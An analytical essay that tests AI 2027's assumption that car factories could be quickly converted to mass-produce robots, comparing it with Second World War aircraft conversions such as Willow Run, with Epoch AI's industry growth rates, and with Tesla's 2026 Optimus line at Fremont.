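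Conversion is again only the first step, before robots take over most of the work. Kokotajlo put the upper limit on growth at an economy that doubles every few weeks, as grass does, or possibly every few hours, as algae do. In a summary, Rodriguez describes the AIs creating a robot economy in months and invites readers to imagine converting all car factories, whereas Kokotajlo himself spoke of buying "a bunch" of them.

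*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario by Larsen, Dean, Halstead, Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo, assumes very different politics. The US and China make a deal, without which superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, and governments also negotiate severe limits on robot production. The world economy still grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, and would grow more without the limits, according to a footnote that a reader quoted under the announcement.

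A 200-fold increase in ten years means growth of about 70% a year, or a doubling every sixteen months. That is only slightly slower than the one-year doubling AI 2027 gives its zones, and it applies to the whole world for a decade. AI 2040 evidently assumes that political decisions would hold robots back more than factories would. But a treaty sets the pace, so AI 2040 doesn't give a competing estimate of how fast a car plant can convert.

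### Forecasts without an emergency

*Android Dreams*, a robotics scenario from November 2025, begins with a "vertical era" from 2026 to 2030, in which companies train robots for one job at a time. A fictional American firm, Waytek, buys cheap Chinese hardware and has people operate it remotely to collect training data. Once the robots sort packages at 80% of human performance, Waytek hires them out to a sorting facility. The early robots therefore come from existing robot makers, and no car plants have to be converted at the start.

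The announcement, which *Research Notes* reproduces, names AI 2027 as an inspiration. Its author, who had spent a year building AI for robots at Tesla and at a company called Dyna, predicts general intelligence for robots by 2031 and more robots than humans by 2045. The world will probably have over nine billion people by then, and if robots last three years, as Todd assumes, keeping nine billion in use takes three billion new ones a year. If AI 2027's million robots a month doubled once a year from the end of 2028, production would reach that rate at the end of 2036. *Android Dreams* is therefore about nine years slower than AI 2027, but it still reaches three times Todd's billion a year.

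Bank of America expects humanoid shipments to grow from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million a year by 2030, as Fortune (2026) reports. That is a little less than doubling every year. It would bring output to 100,000 humanoids a month, a tenth of AI 2027's figure for robots of all kinds, two years later. (Epoch AI gets a world with about 75 million humanoids by 2031 from simply extending recent trends, but considers this highly speculative.)

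A skeptic in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, talking with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, allows 10 to 20 years from a working humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair. He compares this to Waymo, which has working self-driving cars but will still need years to replace most taxis. Waymo has to persuade regulators city by city and has no superintelligence to help it, so the comparison best fits a world in which governments treat robots as an ordinary product. Todd gives a similar figure for such a world, telling a reader that a standard trajectory might take 20 to 30 years at the long end.

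The table sets these accounts beside AI 2027. The time for Todd's assisted version is his five years divided by 10 and by 2.

| Source | Date | Who directs the work | Starting point | Target output | Time allowed | Existing plants converted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman, Dwarkesh Podcast | June 2023 | AI, using human workers | Car industry making 60 million cars a year | A billion robots a year | No figure for conversion | Yes |
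| Todd, 80,000 Hours | January 2025 | People | 10,000 humanoids a year | A billion a year | Under 5 years | Yes |
| Todd, with superintelligence | January 2025 | Superintelligence | 10,000 humanoids a year | A billion a year | 6 months to 2.5 years | Yes |
| AI 2027, race ending | April 2025 | Superintelligence | Existing factories and few robots | A million robots a month | About 13 months | Yes, then new plants |
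| AI 2027, slowdown ending | April 2025 | Near-superintelligence, then superintelligence | 10% of US car plants | A million robots a month | 4 to 5 months | Yes, then new plants |
| Forethought | May 2025 | AI | Today's physical technology | Twice as many robots | One to a few years | At first, then new plants |
| Kokotajlo, interview with Rodriguez | September 2025 | Superintelligence | Car plants, bought or in partnership | A self-expanding robot economy | Months | Yes, then robots build more |
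| *Android Dreams* | November 2025 | Robotics companies at first | Cheap Chinese robots | More robots than humans | Until 2045 | Not needed at the start |
| Bank of America, in Fortune | March 2026 | Existing companies | 90,000 humanoids a year | 1.2 million a year | 4 years | Ordinary market growth |
| Binder | August 2026 | AI | A fully automated economy | Twice the economy's output | About a year | Comes after any conversion |

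## How long did conversion take in the Second World War?

Alexander's three years is about right for Willow Run, the Ford bomber plant west of Detroit. But Willow Run was a new factory on a former farm, so the three years were spent building and filling a plant. Factories that switched from car engines to aircraft engines took about two years to reach full production. The wartime record therefore supports AI 2027's assumed conversion speed somewhat better than its own example, Willow Run, does, although far fewer car plants became aircraft plants than the scenario's short account of the war suggests.

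### Willow Run's three years

In January 1941 Charles Sorensen, Ford's head of manufacturing, visited Consolidated Aircraft in San Diego, which had designed the B-24 heavy bomber and hoped to build one a day. *Willow Run's Glory Days* (Sherman and Shackman) describes how Sorensen went back to his hotel and by four the next morning had sketched a plant that would build one an hour. He thought it would need $200 million and 100,000 workers. Consolidated's president offered Ford an order for 1,000 wing sections, but Sorensen refused to make anything less than the whole plane.

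The government's first plan was more modest than his. Ford was to make 100 "knock-down" sets of B-24 parts a month for other companies to assemble, according to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. Later in 1941 the government raised the monthly target to 150 sets and 200 complete planes. The dates below come mainly from the *Chronology* in a scholarly history of the plant, and the monthly output figures come from Sherman and Shackman.

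| Date | Event | Months since the letter of intent |
|---|---|---|
| February 21, 1941 | The Army Air Corps issues letters of intent to Ford | 0 |
| April 18, 1941 | Ford breaks ground | 2 |
| November 1941 | Production of parts begins | 9 |
| September 10, 1942 | Ford completes the first B-24 | almost 19 |
| January 1943 | 31 planes in the month | 23 |
| June 1943 | 190 planes in the month | 28 |
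| March 1944 | 453 planes in the month | 37 |

Willow Run took almost nineteen months to produce its first unit and just over three years to reach full rate. The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, a museum page, puts the record month in April 1944 instead of March, but the difference hardly matters here. The famous rate of a bomber an hour counts only working hours. In its record month, the plant ran two nine-hour shifts, six days a week, and finished 453 planes in 468 hours.

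Willow Run was a greenfield plant. In late March 1941, 300 men began clearing a 100-acre woodlot on a farm for it, and the government paid for the factory. Alexander seems to have known most of this, since he told Patel that the wartime planners built a giant factory "kind of in the middle of nowhere", but he still treated the three years as the time a conversion took.

Willow Run is still useful evidence about conversion, because getting production going took longer than constructing the building. Ford was making parts there seven months after breaking ground, but needed ten more months to finish a plane and another eighteen to reach full rate. Most of the work would have been the same in an old car plant. Ford sent a first group of 240 people to San Diego to learn how Consolidated built the bomber. They found that Consolidated fitted major components by hand and, on Sorensen's account,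 had no blueprints. Nine hundred people then worked day and night to design the tooling. The bomber's 1,225,000 parts needed more than 30,000 stamping dies, as many as eight or nine car model changes would need. Starting with an empty building in February 1941 might have saved Ford a few months, but it could hardly have saved more than nine, since the tool designers were already at work during construction.

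The same was true of other plants. Of the money spent on aircraft factories under the Army Air Forces, 61% went on machinery and equipment and 35% on buildings. In December 1942 General Arnold, who commanded the air forces, told his staff that the new plants at Tulsa, Fort Worth, Kansas City and Omaha were running at 20% of capacity or less. They had the floor space but would not reach full operation until late 1943.

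### The "comedy of errors"

Alexander expects superintelligence to beat the wartime record partly because the wartime effort was "kind of a comedy of errors". Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run fits that description. Edsel Ford, the company's president, had promised that the bombers would fly in May 1942, according to Business Insider, but the first one was four months late. Critics called the plant "Will it Run". In August 1943 the Army Air Forces confronted the company about its repeated failure to meet production schedules.

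Housing was probably the most avoidable failure. Alexander told Patel that the planners built homes for the workers at the same time as the factories, "and then everything went very quickly". At Willow Run the homes came much later. By early 1942 nobody could find a room within fifteen miles, and some landlords let one room to two tenants who slept in turns. In May the National Housing Agency announced Bomber City, a permanent town of 6,000 homes. In August the War Production Board, which ran the industrial side of the war, cut it to 2,500, two days after the state police evicted workers camping near the plant. In October the agencies made the housing temporary at the request of the United Automobile Workers (UAW) union. The first dormitories opened in February 1943, two years after the letter of intent, and the first family apartments that August. The expressway to Detroit opened in March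 1945, about three months before the plant built its last bomber.

Ford struggled to keep workers because there were no homes near the plant. It was nearly an hour's drive from Detroit, and the government was rationing gasoline and tires. In one month Ford hired 2,900 people and lost 3,100. The plant employed more than 22,000 people by June 1942, before it had finished a single plane, and 42,506 a year later. By June 1944, three months after the record month, the workforce had fallen by a third. Sorensen had overestimated the number of workers he would need by more than half, but he had correctly predicted that the plant could build a bomber an hour.

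The design changes are harder to call a mistake. Ford's methods depended on a fixed design, and every change to the B-24 meant slow and expensive changes to the assembly line. But the changes came from combat, where crews needed more armor, guns or fuel than the designers had allowed for. According to *The Production Record*, the next chapter of the official history, the air forces let factories keep building a standard model and sent finished planes to separate modification centers for refitting. The first center opened in January 1942, there were eventually 28, and at their peak they employed more than 45,000 people. A better manager might have set them up earlier but could not have foreseen everything the crews would ask for. The first robots off a converted line would probably also have faults that show up only in use.

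Some of Ford's apparent mistakes came from learning to build planes its own way. Consolidated made one landing-gear pivot from many pieces of steel with nearly a hundred welds, each needing an X-ray. Ford's engineers redesigned it as three large castings. They also made the controversial choice to use hard steel dies where aircraft makers preferred soft ones, but the steel dies were more precise and lasted longer. This work delayed the first bombers but made later ones cheaper. The price of a B-24 fell from $238,000 in 1942 to $137,000 in 1944.

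Other delays began before Ford had a contract. Since 1927 the War Department had been asking Congress to pay for "educational orders", small contracts that would let a company practice making a weapon before a war. Congress provided substantial funding only in 1939, and the Air Corps got none of it until 1940. The Air Corps eventually received $14.5 million, including $11 million in 1941 for Ford, Chrysler and Hudson to prepare for bomber work. By then Ford was already designing the tools for actual bomber production.

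Managers were also in short supply. The five leading airframe companies employed an average of 3,500 people at the end of 1938 and over 100,000 at the end of 1943. *The Production Record* quotes a study that called the time these companies needed to build up their management one of the main limits on the expansion. Superintelligent managers would most plausibly remove this delay, of all the wartime delays.

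According to the official history, a new aircraft assembly plant took an average of eighteen months from the start of construction to produce its first acceptable plane, and thirty-one to reach full operation. Willow Run took about seventeen months from ground-breaking to its first bomber and thirty-five to full rate. So it completed its first plane on an ordinary schedule but then took eighteen months to ramp up, five more than average. That gap slightly overstates the time Ford lost to mistakes, because the average includes fighter plants, which were generally quicker, and because Willow Run was climbing to a higher output than any other plant.

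If Ford had kept Edsel's promise of May 1942 and then ramped up in the average thirteen months, it would have reached full rate about twenty-eight months after the letter of intent instead of thirty-seven, a saving of about a quarter. Perfect management would have saved more, because the average plant made mistakes too. The official history attributes late deliveries across the industry to poor management as well as shortages of labor and materials. But a threefold speed-up requires a saving of two thirds. Avoiding the blunders peculiar to Willow Run would provide only a small part of that, and the rest would have to come from doing the ordinary work faster.

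People who inspected the plant at the time disagreed about how bad it was. Senator Harry Truman, who led a committee on waste in war production, visited in April 1942 and February 1943. The Henry Ford describes him as unimpressed by the company's complaints about design changes. But according to a May 1943 magazine article quoted by Sherman and Shackman, his committee concluded that Willow Run compared favorably with any other aircraft plant in the country.

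### Reuther's 500 planes a day

The government could have started converting car plants in 1940, and some people urged it to. President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes that May, and Henry Ford announced that he could make 1,000 a day. But the carmakers were enjoying their best sales since 1929, and the aircraft makers did not want them as competitors.

In December 1940 Walter Reuther of the UAW proposed that the car industry build 500 fighters a day without cutting its output of cars. He argued that half the industry's capacity was idle and that its engine plants could easily switch to aircraft engines. Under his plan, the companies would pool their machine tools under a board that included labor representatives. Even with only 300 working days a year, that would have been 150,000 fighters annually. The United States made about 96,000 military planes of all kinds in 1944, its best year.

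Much of the argument was about how many of its existing tools a converted plant could use. The car companies said only 10 or 15% of their machine tools could make munitions. Labor leaders and the machine-tool industry said 50%. By June 1942 the car industry had converted 66% of its machine tools. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* concludes that the companies had been inclined to play down what was possible.

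The 66% figure covers munitions of every kind, so it does not show that two thirds of Detroit's tools could make aircraft. In 1941 more than half of the car industry's munitions, by value, were motor vehicles and their parts, which needed little or no conversion. A lathe that went from making car axles to making army truck axles would presumably count toward the 66%. The figure does show that the companies were far too pessimistic about war work in general.

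Not all the objections to Reuther's plan were self-serving. *Debate; Reuther Plan ‑ WPR and C.E. Wilson* calls 500 planes a day "ridiculous on the face of it", because some of the machine tools and skills that planes require did not exist in Detroit in late 1940. It adds that when Ford began making Pratt & Whitney aircraft engines in a specially built plant, the first test runs showed how hard car workers found the narrow tolerances. The Air Corps thought that car factories lacked the space and clearances to assemble large aircraft without extensive alterations. Humanoid robots are much smaller, so they would not pose that problem.

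The official historians think the main weakness of Reuther's plan was that he had picked the wrong plane. By late 1940 the shortage was of bombers, and building 500 fighters a day would have used up materials that bombers needed. The plan would also have required the Air Corps to stop changing its designs, and the historians think freezing the 1940 models might have been disastrous. They also doubt that the car industry could have built so many planes while keeping up its output of cars.

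The government dropped the plan by the end of January 1941. Even if the plan was sound, no carmaker would convert and give up its place in the market unless its competitors did the same. The government instead paid for new factories and left most of the old ones making cars. In May 1941 it announced that car production would have to fall by 20% from August, and the companies spent the months before the cut stockpiling steel and building as many cars as they could.

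After Pearl Harbor, the government stopped passenger car production from the end of January 1942. The 66% figure dates from less than five months later. This is probably the best wartime evidence for a fast conversion, and it came once every company had to convert at the same time. But the companies already held about $4 billion in munitions contracts when the United States entered the war, so they had begun planning and ordering tools well before the shutdown. A factory also needs more than converted machine tools to reach full output.

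AI 2027 avoids the problem of competition by having an AI company buy the plants or partner with their owners. A buyer that doesn't care about selling cars has no market share to protect. But if it takes over only 10% of the industry, the other carmakers would still compete with it for steel, parts and workers, much as they competed with the aircraft program in 1941.

### How long the real conversions took

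The official history gives average times for several kinds of aircraft project. The last two columns show those times divided by the speed-up factors that the AI 2027 team has used.

| Type of project | Months to full production | Divided by 3 | Divided by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a new aircraft assembly plant | 31 | 10 | 6 |
| Switching an aircraft plant to another type of plane | 28 | 9 | 6 |
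| Building a new engine plant | 23 | 8 | 5 |
| Converting a car-engine factory to aircraft engines | about 23 | 8 | 5 |
| Expanding an aircraft plant already in production | 21 | 7 | 4 |

The car-engine factories are the nearest match to what AI 2027 describes. They took about twenty-three months to convert, so the work would need to go only twice as fast to finish within a year. With the fivefold speed-up that the authors call a reasonable guess, it would take between four and five months, roughly the time the slowdown ending allows. Alexander could have made his case with a smaller speed-up if he had used a real conversion.

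But converting an engine factory took about as long as building a new one. According to the official history, the special machinery took about as long to make as the factory took to build, so a company that already had a factory still had to wait for its tools. Across factories in general, conversion was usually quicker than new construction, but the history doesn't give the difference. These averages also come from plants that moved between fairly similar products. Car engines and aircraft engines have much more in common than car bodies and airframes do, which is why the car companies entered the aircraft program by making engines.

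During the twenty-eight months it took to change from one plane to another, plants usually kept making the old plane while they prepared for the new one, so they lost far less than twenty-eight months of production. A car plant could likewise keep building cars until its robot tooling arrived. This would reduce the production lost to conversion, but the first robot would not be built any sooner.

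Outside the established aircraft companies, only Ford and General Motors' Eastern Aircraft Division assembled planes on a large scale, and only Eastern did so in converted car plants. GM formed Eastern early in 1942 from car-parts and assembly plants on the East Coast to build the Wildcat fighter and the Avenger torpedo bomber for the Navy. Both were existing designs by Grumman, an established maker of naval aircraft. Eastern's first Wildcat flight is usually dated to the end of August 1942 and its first Avenger flight to November, so the first planes took about seven to ten months. Eastern began producing in quantity in 1943 and output was still rising in 1944, so reaching full rate took roughly two years or more.

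Eastern finished its first plane in less than half the time Willow Run took. It had buildings and a workforce from the start, and its planes were smaller than a B-24. Its output then rose slowly, much more like output at the other manufacturers. AI 2027's target is a rate of output, so the two years are a better comparison than the time to a first plane.

Willow Run was converted much faster after the war. Ford gave up the plant in 1945, and another company used it to make cars and cargo planes. In 1953 a fire wrecked the General Motors plant that made automatic transmissions. GM took over Willow Run, refitted it in twelve weeks and began making transmissions there. Unlike Ford in 1941, GM already had a finished design and knew how to make the product. A company that had been making a robot for years might convert a second plant about as quickly if it could get the tools. Converting a plant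 to make a robot that nobody had yet mass-produced would be much harder.

Together, these cases cover a fairly small part of the wartime aircraft program. Twelve large prewar aircraft plants, with big extensions, produced more than half of all airframe weight between 1940 and 1944, and new assembly plants produced over 35%. Carmakers built more than half of the engine horsepower under license, but most of the country's engines came from new factories. Buick, Studebaker and Ford built new engine plants instead of using their existing ones, though Packard converted an unused plant in Detroit. The war is therefore good evidence that car companies can learn to make aircraft, but much weaker evidence about converting car factories.

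### Did factories get better or worse at their work?

Workers at a converted plant have to learn to make its new product, and economists have reached different conclusions about how well wartime industry did this. The economic historian Alexander Field argues, in a 2022 book on the mobilization, that productivity in American manufacturing fell during the war because factories had to switch suddenly to unfamiliar goods and shortages left workers and machines idle. The economist Ethan Ilzetzki finds that wartime aircraft plants already short of capacity raised their productivity most when orders surged, an effect he calls learning by necessity.

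Field and Ilzetzki could both be right. Field looks at all of manufacturing, so his figures include the disruption of changing over, while Ilzetzki compares aircraft plants with one another once they had orders to fill. If so, a converted plant in AI 2027 would do badly at first and then improve quickly under pressure.

Aircraft plants became much more productive during the war, according to official figures. In January 1943 Boeing's Seattle plant needed 35,400 hours of labor to build a B-17 bomber, and a year later it needed 18,600. Republic cut the hours for a P-47 fighter from 22,200 to 9,100. Across the industry, daily output per employee rose from about 1 pound of airframe in July 1941 to 2.7 pounds in July 1944. Between 1940 and 1944 floor space grew perhaps twelvefold and the workforce sixteenfold, but the weight of aircraft produced grew forty-five-fold. *The Production Record* credits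 new production techniques with more of the increase than any other factor.

These gains came too late to help with the first planes. Boeing had been building B-17s for years and still nearly halved its labor hours per plane in 1943. AI managers might achieve such gains sooner by working out the best methods in advance, or by copying what one plant learned to all the others at once. If they can't, robots would take much more labor to build in the first year than in later years. In that first year, the scenario has few robots and depends on newly trained people.

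### How fast did whole industries grow?

Timings for single plants don't show how quickly a country can raise its total output, since plants start at different times and some never convert. An April 2026 report by Epoch AI is about how fast people could scale up robot production without superintelligent help. For several industries, it gives the annual growth multiplier for total output before and after a sudden rise in demand. The last column of the table gives the calculated time for each industry to grow sixtyfold at its faster rate.

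| Industry | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | Years to grow sixtyfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes | 1.25 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| US tanks | 2.57 | 4.47 | 2.7 |
| Soviet tanks | 1.32 | 1.91 | 6.3 |
| US synthetic rubber | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 2.7 |

The fighter figure fits the official record fairly well. Total aircraft weight rose forty-five-fold over four years, or about 2.6 times a year on average. It rose faster than the number of military planes because the planes were getting heavier. The number rose about sixteenfold, or a doubling every year. Synthetic rubber grew fastest, but it started from almost nothing, and Epoch AI notes that the industry took four years to build even with huge government spending.

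Humanoid production would have to grow about sixtyfold to meet AI 2027's target of a million robots a month with humanoids alone. In an example in the report, where growth slows a little from today's pace, the world is making about 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027, while the target is equivalent to 12 million a year. If humanoid production then grew as fast as American fighter production did during the war, it would reach 560,000 a year after one year, 1.6 million after two, 4.4 million after three and 12.3 million after four. If it grew as fast as American tank production, it would reach 4 million a year after two years and pass 12 million about nine months later.

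These times are close to Alexander's three years, although they measure something different. A threefold speed-up would shorten the tank case to about eleven months and the fighter case to sixteen. A fivefold speed-up would shorten them to between six and a half and ten months. The growth figures are therefore compatible with AI 2027's timetable if one accepts the speed-up. But a fourfold speed-up, which fits four years of growth into one, means multiplying output by sixty in a single year, and output in the fastest-growing industry in the table grew less than fivefold in a year.

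The example could be too harsh on the scenario. Robot production is already growing faster than fighter production was before the war. In the example, humanoid output is doubling every nine months when the shock arrives, or growing about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by Epoch AI's factor of 1.4 to 2.2 for a shock gives growth of 3.5- to 5.5-fold a year, so output would take roughly two and a half to three and a quarter years to grow sixtyfold.

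AI 2027 also counts machines other than humanoids. The world made about 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. If arms like these count towards the million robots a month, output has to grow from at least 770,000 robots a year at the end of 2027, which is about a sixteenfold increase instead of sixtyfold. That growth would take a little under two years at the wartime rate for American tanks, and about two years and eight months at the rate for fighters.

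## Is a car plant closer to a robot plant than it was to a bomber plant?

The wartime record supports AI 2027 only if converting a car plant to robots is about as hard as converting one to aircraft was. A car plant today is probably closer to a robot plant than a car plant of 1941 was to a bomber plant in the size of the product, the kinds of parts and the precision they need. But wartime companies copied planes that already flew, and nobody has yet mass-produced a humanoid robot that can do a factory worker's job. Tesla is trying to. In 2026 it cleared out a car line in Fremont, California, and began making robots there within nine months of announcing the plan, though its chief executive, Elon Musk, expects to need at least another year to reach the planned production rate.

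### Better factories, harder products

When Alexander described the bomber conversions on the podcast, Patel said he assumed that bombers were much less sophisticated than humanoid robots. Alexander answered that the bomber factories of the time were also much less sophisticated than today's car factories. Patel began to say something about the speed of conversion, then changed the subject to biomedicine.

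Alexander's answer is partly persuasive, because if products and factories have both improved since 1941, the step from one product to the next may be no bigger than it was then. But a better factory makes conversion easier only if its equipment suits the new product. Much of a modern car plant's sophistication is in the presses and welding robots that quickly turn sheet steel into car bodies. A humanoid has no body shell of that kind. Most of the work of building a humanoid is assembling, wiring and calibrating its joints, which a press line can't do.

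Sophisticated equipment may even be harder to convert. Many wartime machine tools were general-purpose, so a lathe that had cut car parts could also cut parts for a gun. This probably helps explain how the car industry had converted 66% of its machine tools by June 1942. An engineer can reprogram a modern welding robot, but the fixtures around it hold the panels of one car model.

Tesla seems to have kept very little of the old line in place at Fremont. Tesla took 46 days to dismantle the equipment that had built its Model S and Model X cars, according to a Russian news report, *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026), though it may have reused some of that equipment elsewhere. Converting the plant saved Tesla the time needed to put up a building and connect it to power, but it still had to order and install a whole production line.

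The Russian report also makes Patel's assumption look less certain. Musk said Tesla had about 10,000 components and production details to sort out on its Optimus robot. Ford's B-24 had 1,225,000 parts. The counts aren't really comparable, since the bomber figure presumably includes every repeated part and Musk's may count each distinct part only once. Still, it isn't obvious that a humanoid is harder to build than a heavy bomber. Much of the difficulty in building a humanoid is of a newer kind, because dozens of motors and sensors have to work together under unfinished software.

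### What cars and robots have in common

Todd raised a version of Patel's objection in January 2025, in his exchange with Kokotajlo under his article on scaling up robots. He suspected that the gap between a car factory and a combat aircraft factory in the 1940s was much smaller than the gap between a car factory and an advanced robot factory now. Kokotajlo wasn't sure, but he didn't think the modern gap was that big. He said cars and humanoids both use batteries, electronics, chips, electric motors and sensors, and seem to need similar tolerances. Neither needs a clean room, and a humanoid doesn't need any exotic materials that a car doesn't. He could think of one very expensive machine that carmakers use and robot makers don't need, the gigapress, which casts large sections of a car body in one piece.

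Not needing a gigapress is a better reason to build a new robot plant than to convert a car plant. A company building on an empty site saves the money it would have spent on the press, whereas a company that takes over a car plant gets the press anyway and gains only floor space by removing it.

The argument about shared components is stronger, and Tesla's plans partly support it. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) describes a computing cluster that the company uses to develop both self-driving software for its cars and control software for its humanoids. But on Tesla's second-quarter earnings call (2026), Musk said that everything on the robot is new and that it has no existing supply chain.

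Kokotajlo was talking about kinds of component and Musk about actual parts. A car and a humanoid both contain electric motors, but an electric car has one or a few large ones to drive its wheels, while a humanoid has dozens of small ones, each with its own gearing and sensors. A company that makes car motors understands the technology and may already employ the right engineers, but it would still have to design a new motor and tool up to make it. Wartime carmakers had a similar advantage when they moved from car engines to aircraft engines, and they still took about twenty-three months.

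The comparison with engines suggests that assembly plants may be the wrong part of the car industry to convert. Epoch AI notes that makers of robot reducers, the precision gearboxes in the joints, work to tolerances of micrometers and don't need clean rooms. That supports Kokotajlo on precision, but the car workers used to such tolerances mostly make gears and transmissions, often in a different plant from the one that welds the bodies. A planner who wanted robots quickly might convert the gear and transmission plants before the assembly lines.

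### More joints, more hours

After readers objected, Todd accepted a factor of two for a humanoid's extra joints and machine time. That could well be too low for robots with good hands. Epoch AI puts the current Optimus at roughly 50 actuators (units that move a joint) per hand. If that is right, Tesla's target of 20,000 robots a week at Fremont would mean fitting two million actuators a week in the hands alone, which is more like making consumer electronics than assembling cars.

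Kokotajlo had a simpler machine in mind, a "minimum viable" humanoid that can replace factory and construction workers but might need to stay plugged in, wear out after a year, and do some tasks at half speed because its fingers are too fat. Another reader supported him by citing a robot that students had built from about $30,000 of parts. With a person controlling it remotely, it could make beds, fold laundry and empty a dishwasher. Epoch AI makes a related point about software, noting that the robotics company Physical Intelligence has achieved high precision with simple grippers. If good software can make up for clumsy hands, a converted plant could avoid making many of the hardest parts.

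Wear is harder to avoid. When one reader raised the cost of servicing robots, Todd replied that he assumed they would last only three years on average, and that repair shops would become as common as those for cars. The reader answered that Americans drive about 45,000 miles in three years, whereas a car running twenty hours a day would cover about a million. He guessed that such a car would need two new engines and three new transmissions, if it could be kept running at all. The same kind of part may therefore be good enough for a car but not for a robot on that schedule.

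A short working life would also reduce the number of robots that AI 2027's target could keep in use. At a million robots a month, the total would level off at 36 million if each robot lasted three years, because all new robots would then be replacing worn-out ones. If each lasted only a year, as Kokotajlo was prepared to accept, the total would level off at 12 million.

The most basic objection is that today's robots can't do the work. Epoch AI says that most humanoids now on sale do little useful work, and that customers mainly want them for research or marketing. Todd wondered whether people might need more than a decade to reach production of 10,000 sufficiently capable robots a year. Kokotajlo replied that the bottleneck had been software. He said a hand as dexterous as a human one was difficult but possible, and probably already existed as an expensive prototype. Patel later conceded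 that robots might be mostly a software problem. The objection is much weaker in a scenario that already assumes superintelligence, because an AI that is better than people at every cognitive task should be able to write the control software, though it might still need a lot of robots to practice on.

Little of this applies to self-driving vehicles, which AI 2027 also counts towards its million robots a month. A car plant hardly needs converting to make them. Tesla started production of the Cybercab, a robotaxi, in the second quarter of 2026 and lists a capacity of more than 125,000 a year. Much of the car industry's early war work needed little conversion for the same reason. The target would be much easier to meet if a large share of the million were vehicles, but vehicles can't install machines or build factories.

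### Wartime plants had a plane to copy

Ford, Eastern and the carmakers that built aircraft engines all worked from other companies' designs. They still had to adapt those designs for mass production, but someone else had already shown that the product worked.

In AI 2027, much of this has to happen at once. Kokotajlo told Patel that companies would be "downloading super intelligent designs and manufacturing them and then testing them". This saves time if the design is nearly right, but if a test shows that a joint is too weak, the company and its suppliers may have to replace their molds, fixtures and test equipment. Car companies avoid some of this rework by testing a new model before they commit to the final tools, which is one reason new models take years.

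Alexander suggested to Patel that superintelligences would have much better physics simulations than engineers have now, though not perfect ones. Simulation should help most with problems like parts that don't fit or motors that overheat. Wear is probably harder to simulate, because it depends on dirt, lubrication and small differences between parts. Building more prototypes only partly helps, because even a thousand robots running for a month don't show how a robot wears after the first month. Engineers can speed up aging by increasing the loads, but this may cause failures that would never happen in normal use and miss ones that would.

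The converted plants could avoid most of the problem by copying a robot that already works. In his January comment, Kokotajlo described the first million robots as only slightly better than existing ones, an approach close to that of the wartime planners. The plants would make a proven robot first and switch to a better one later. Switching would also take time, as it did for the wartime aircraft plants that took an average of twenty-eight months to change planes.

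How mature the robot design is therefore depends on what robot companies have achieved by the time superintelligence arrives. If one of them has been making a reliable humanoid for several years, the AIs can copy its design. On AI 2027's original dates they would have very little to copy, because even Tesla was still changing its design in late 2026.

### How long conversion takes now

Epoch AI estimates that a company can fully retool an American assembly plant in 6 to 10 months. Its estimate for Ford's switch from gasoline to electric vehicles at its 3-million-square-foot Louisville plant is 8 to 10 months. In China, Tesla's Shanghai factory went from ground-breaking to trial production in 8 months. Epoch AI thinks a new Chinese factory takes about 6 to 9 months if cost is not a constraint, though 10 to 12 is more usual, and allows two years or more in most Western countries. Converting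 a plant instead of building a new one can therefore save well over a year in the US, but may save almost no time in China.

These times under human managers already match the scenario, since Alexander's threefold speed-up gives twelve months and the fivefold one about seven. Superintelligence seems unnecessary to reach these speeds at a single plant making a familiar kind of product.

But Epoch AI uses these figures as the delay before new capacity comes online, so they are closer to the time to first unit than to the time to full rate, which is what Alexander's three years describe. Eastern's converted plants took about as long to reach a first unit in the war, and then took much longer to build up output. The products also changed less. Tesla was already making the Model 3 in California when it built the Shanghai plant to make the same car, and Louisville went from one kind of car-sized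 vehicle to another.

The number of plants that have to convert at once also matters. Epoch AI estimates the floor space a humanoid robot factory needs from RoboFab, a plant run by the American company Agility. RoboFab has 70,000 square feet and a target of 10,000 robots a year. Epoch AI cuts this target to 6,000 to allow for optimism, which gives about 0.09 robots per square foot per year. Car plants make about 0.1 cars per square foot per year, so the estimate supports AI 2027's assumption that a converted plant makes roughly one robot for each car it used to make. The support is weak, though, because RoboFab currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, which is at most a fourteenth of a car plant's output per square foot.

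Even at the higher figure, making 12 million humanoids a year would take about 133 million square feet of floor space, or 44 plants the size of the one in Louisville. At Epoch AI's density, the whole American car industry would need slightly less space to make the million cars a month in AI 2027's calculation.

Getting production lines built would probably be harder than finding workers. Epoch AI expects that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 factory staff, and most of the staff could train during construction. But all 44 plants would need production lines in the same few months. Ford could retool Louisville in under a year partly because the companies that build such lines weren't doing the same job for every other car plant in the country. Epoch AI expects that if demand for robots jumped at the end of 2027, manufacturers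 would spend much of 2028 adding capacity instead of making robots.

### Tesla's robot line at Fremont

Tesla's Fremont plant is the most direct test so far of the kind of conversion AI 2027 describes, because Tesla is replacing a car line there with a line for humanoid robots. The City of Fremont's *Fremont Tesla Factory Chosen as Location for Optimus Manufacturing Line* (January 28, 2026) confirms that Tesla was ending its Model S and Model X lines at the plant but would keep making the Model 3 and Model Y. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) describes their replacement as a first-generation line designed to build a million robots a year.

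| Date | Event | Months since January announcement |
|---|---|---|
| January 28, 2026 | City confirms the robot line | 0 |
| Early May 2026 | Tesla builds the last Model S and Model X | just over 3 |
| July 2026 | Tesla has removed the car lines and is installing the robot lines | about 6 |
| October 21, 2026 | Tesla reports the start of production | almost 9 |
| Late 2027 or after | Musk's estimate for reaching 20,000 robots a week | 21 or more |

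Tesla started building robots about two months later than planned. In April Musk said that production would begin in late July or by August, according to Digital Today (2026). EVXL's *Tesla Builds Last Model S And Model X At Fremont* (2026) reported on May 10 that the last cars had come off the line on schedule. Even with the delay, the physical changeover took only about five and a half months, slightly faster than Epoch AI's range for an American retool.

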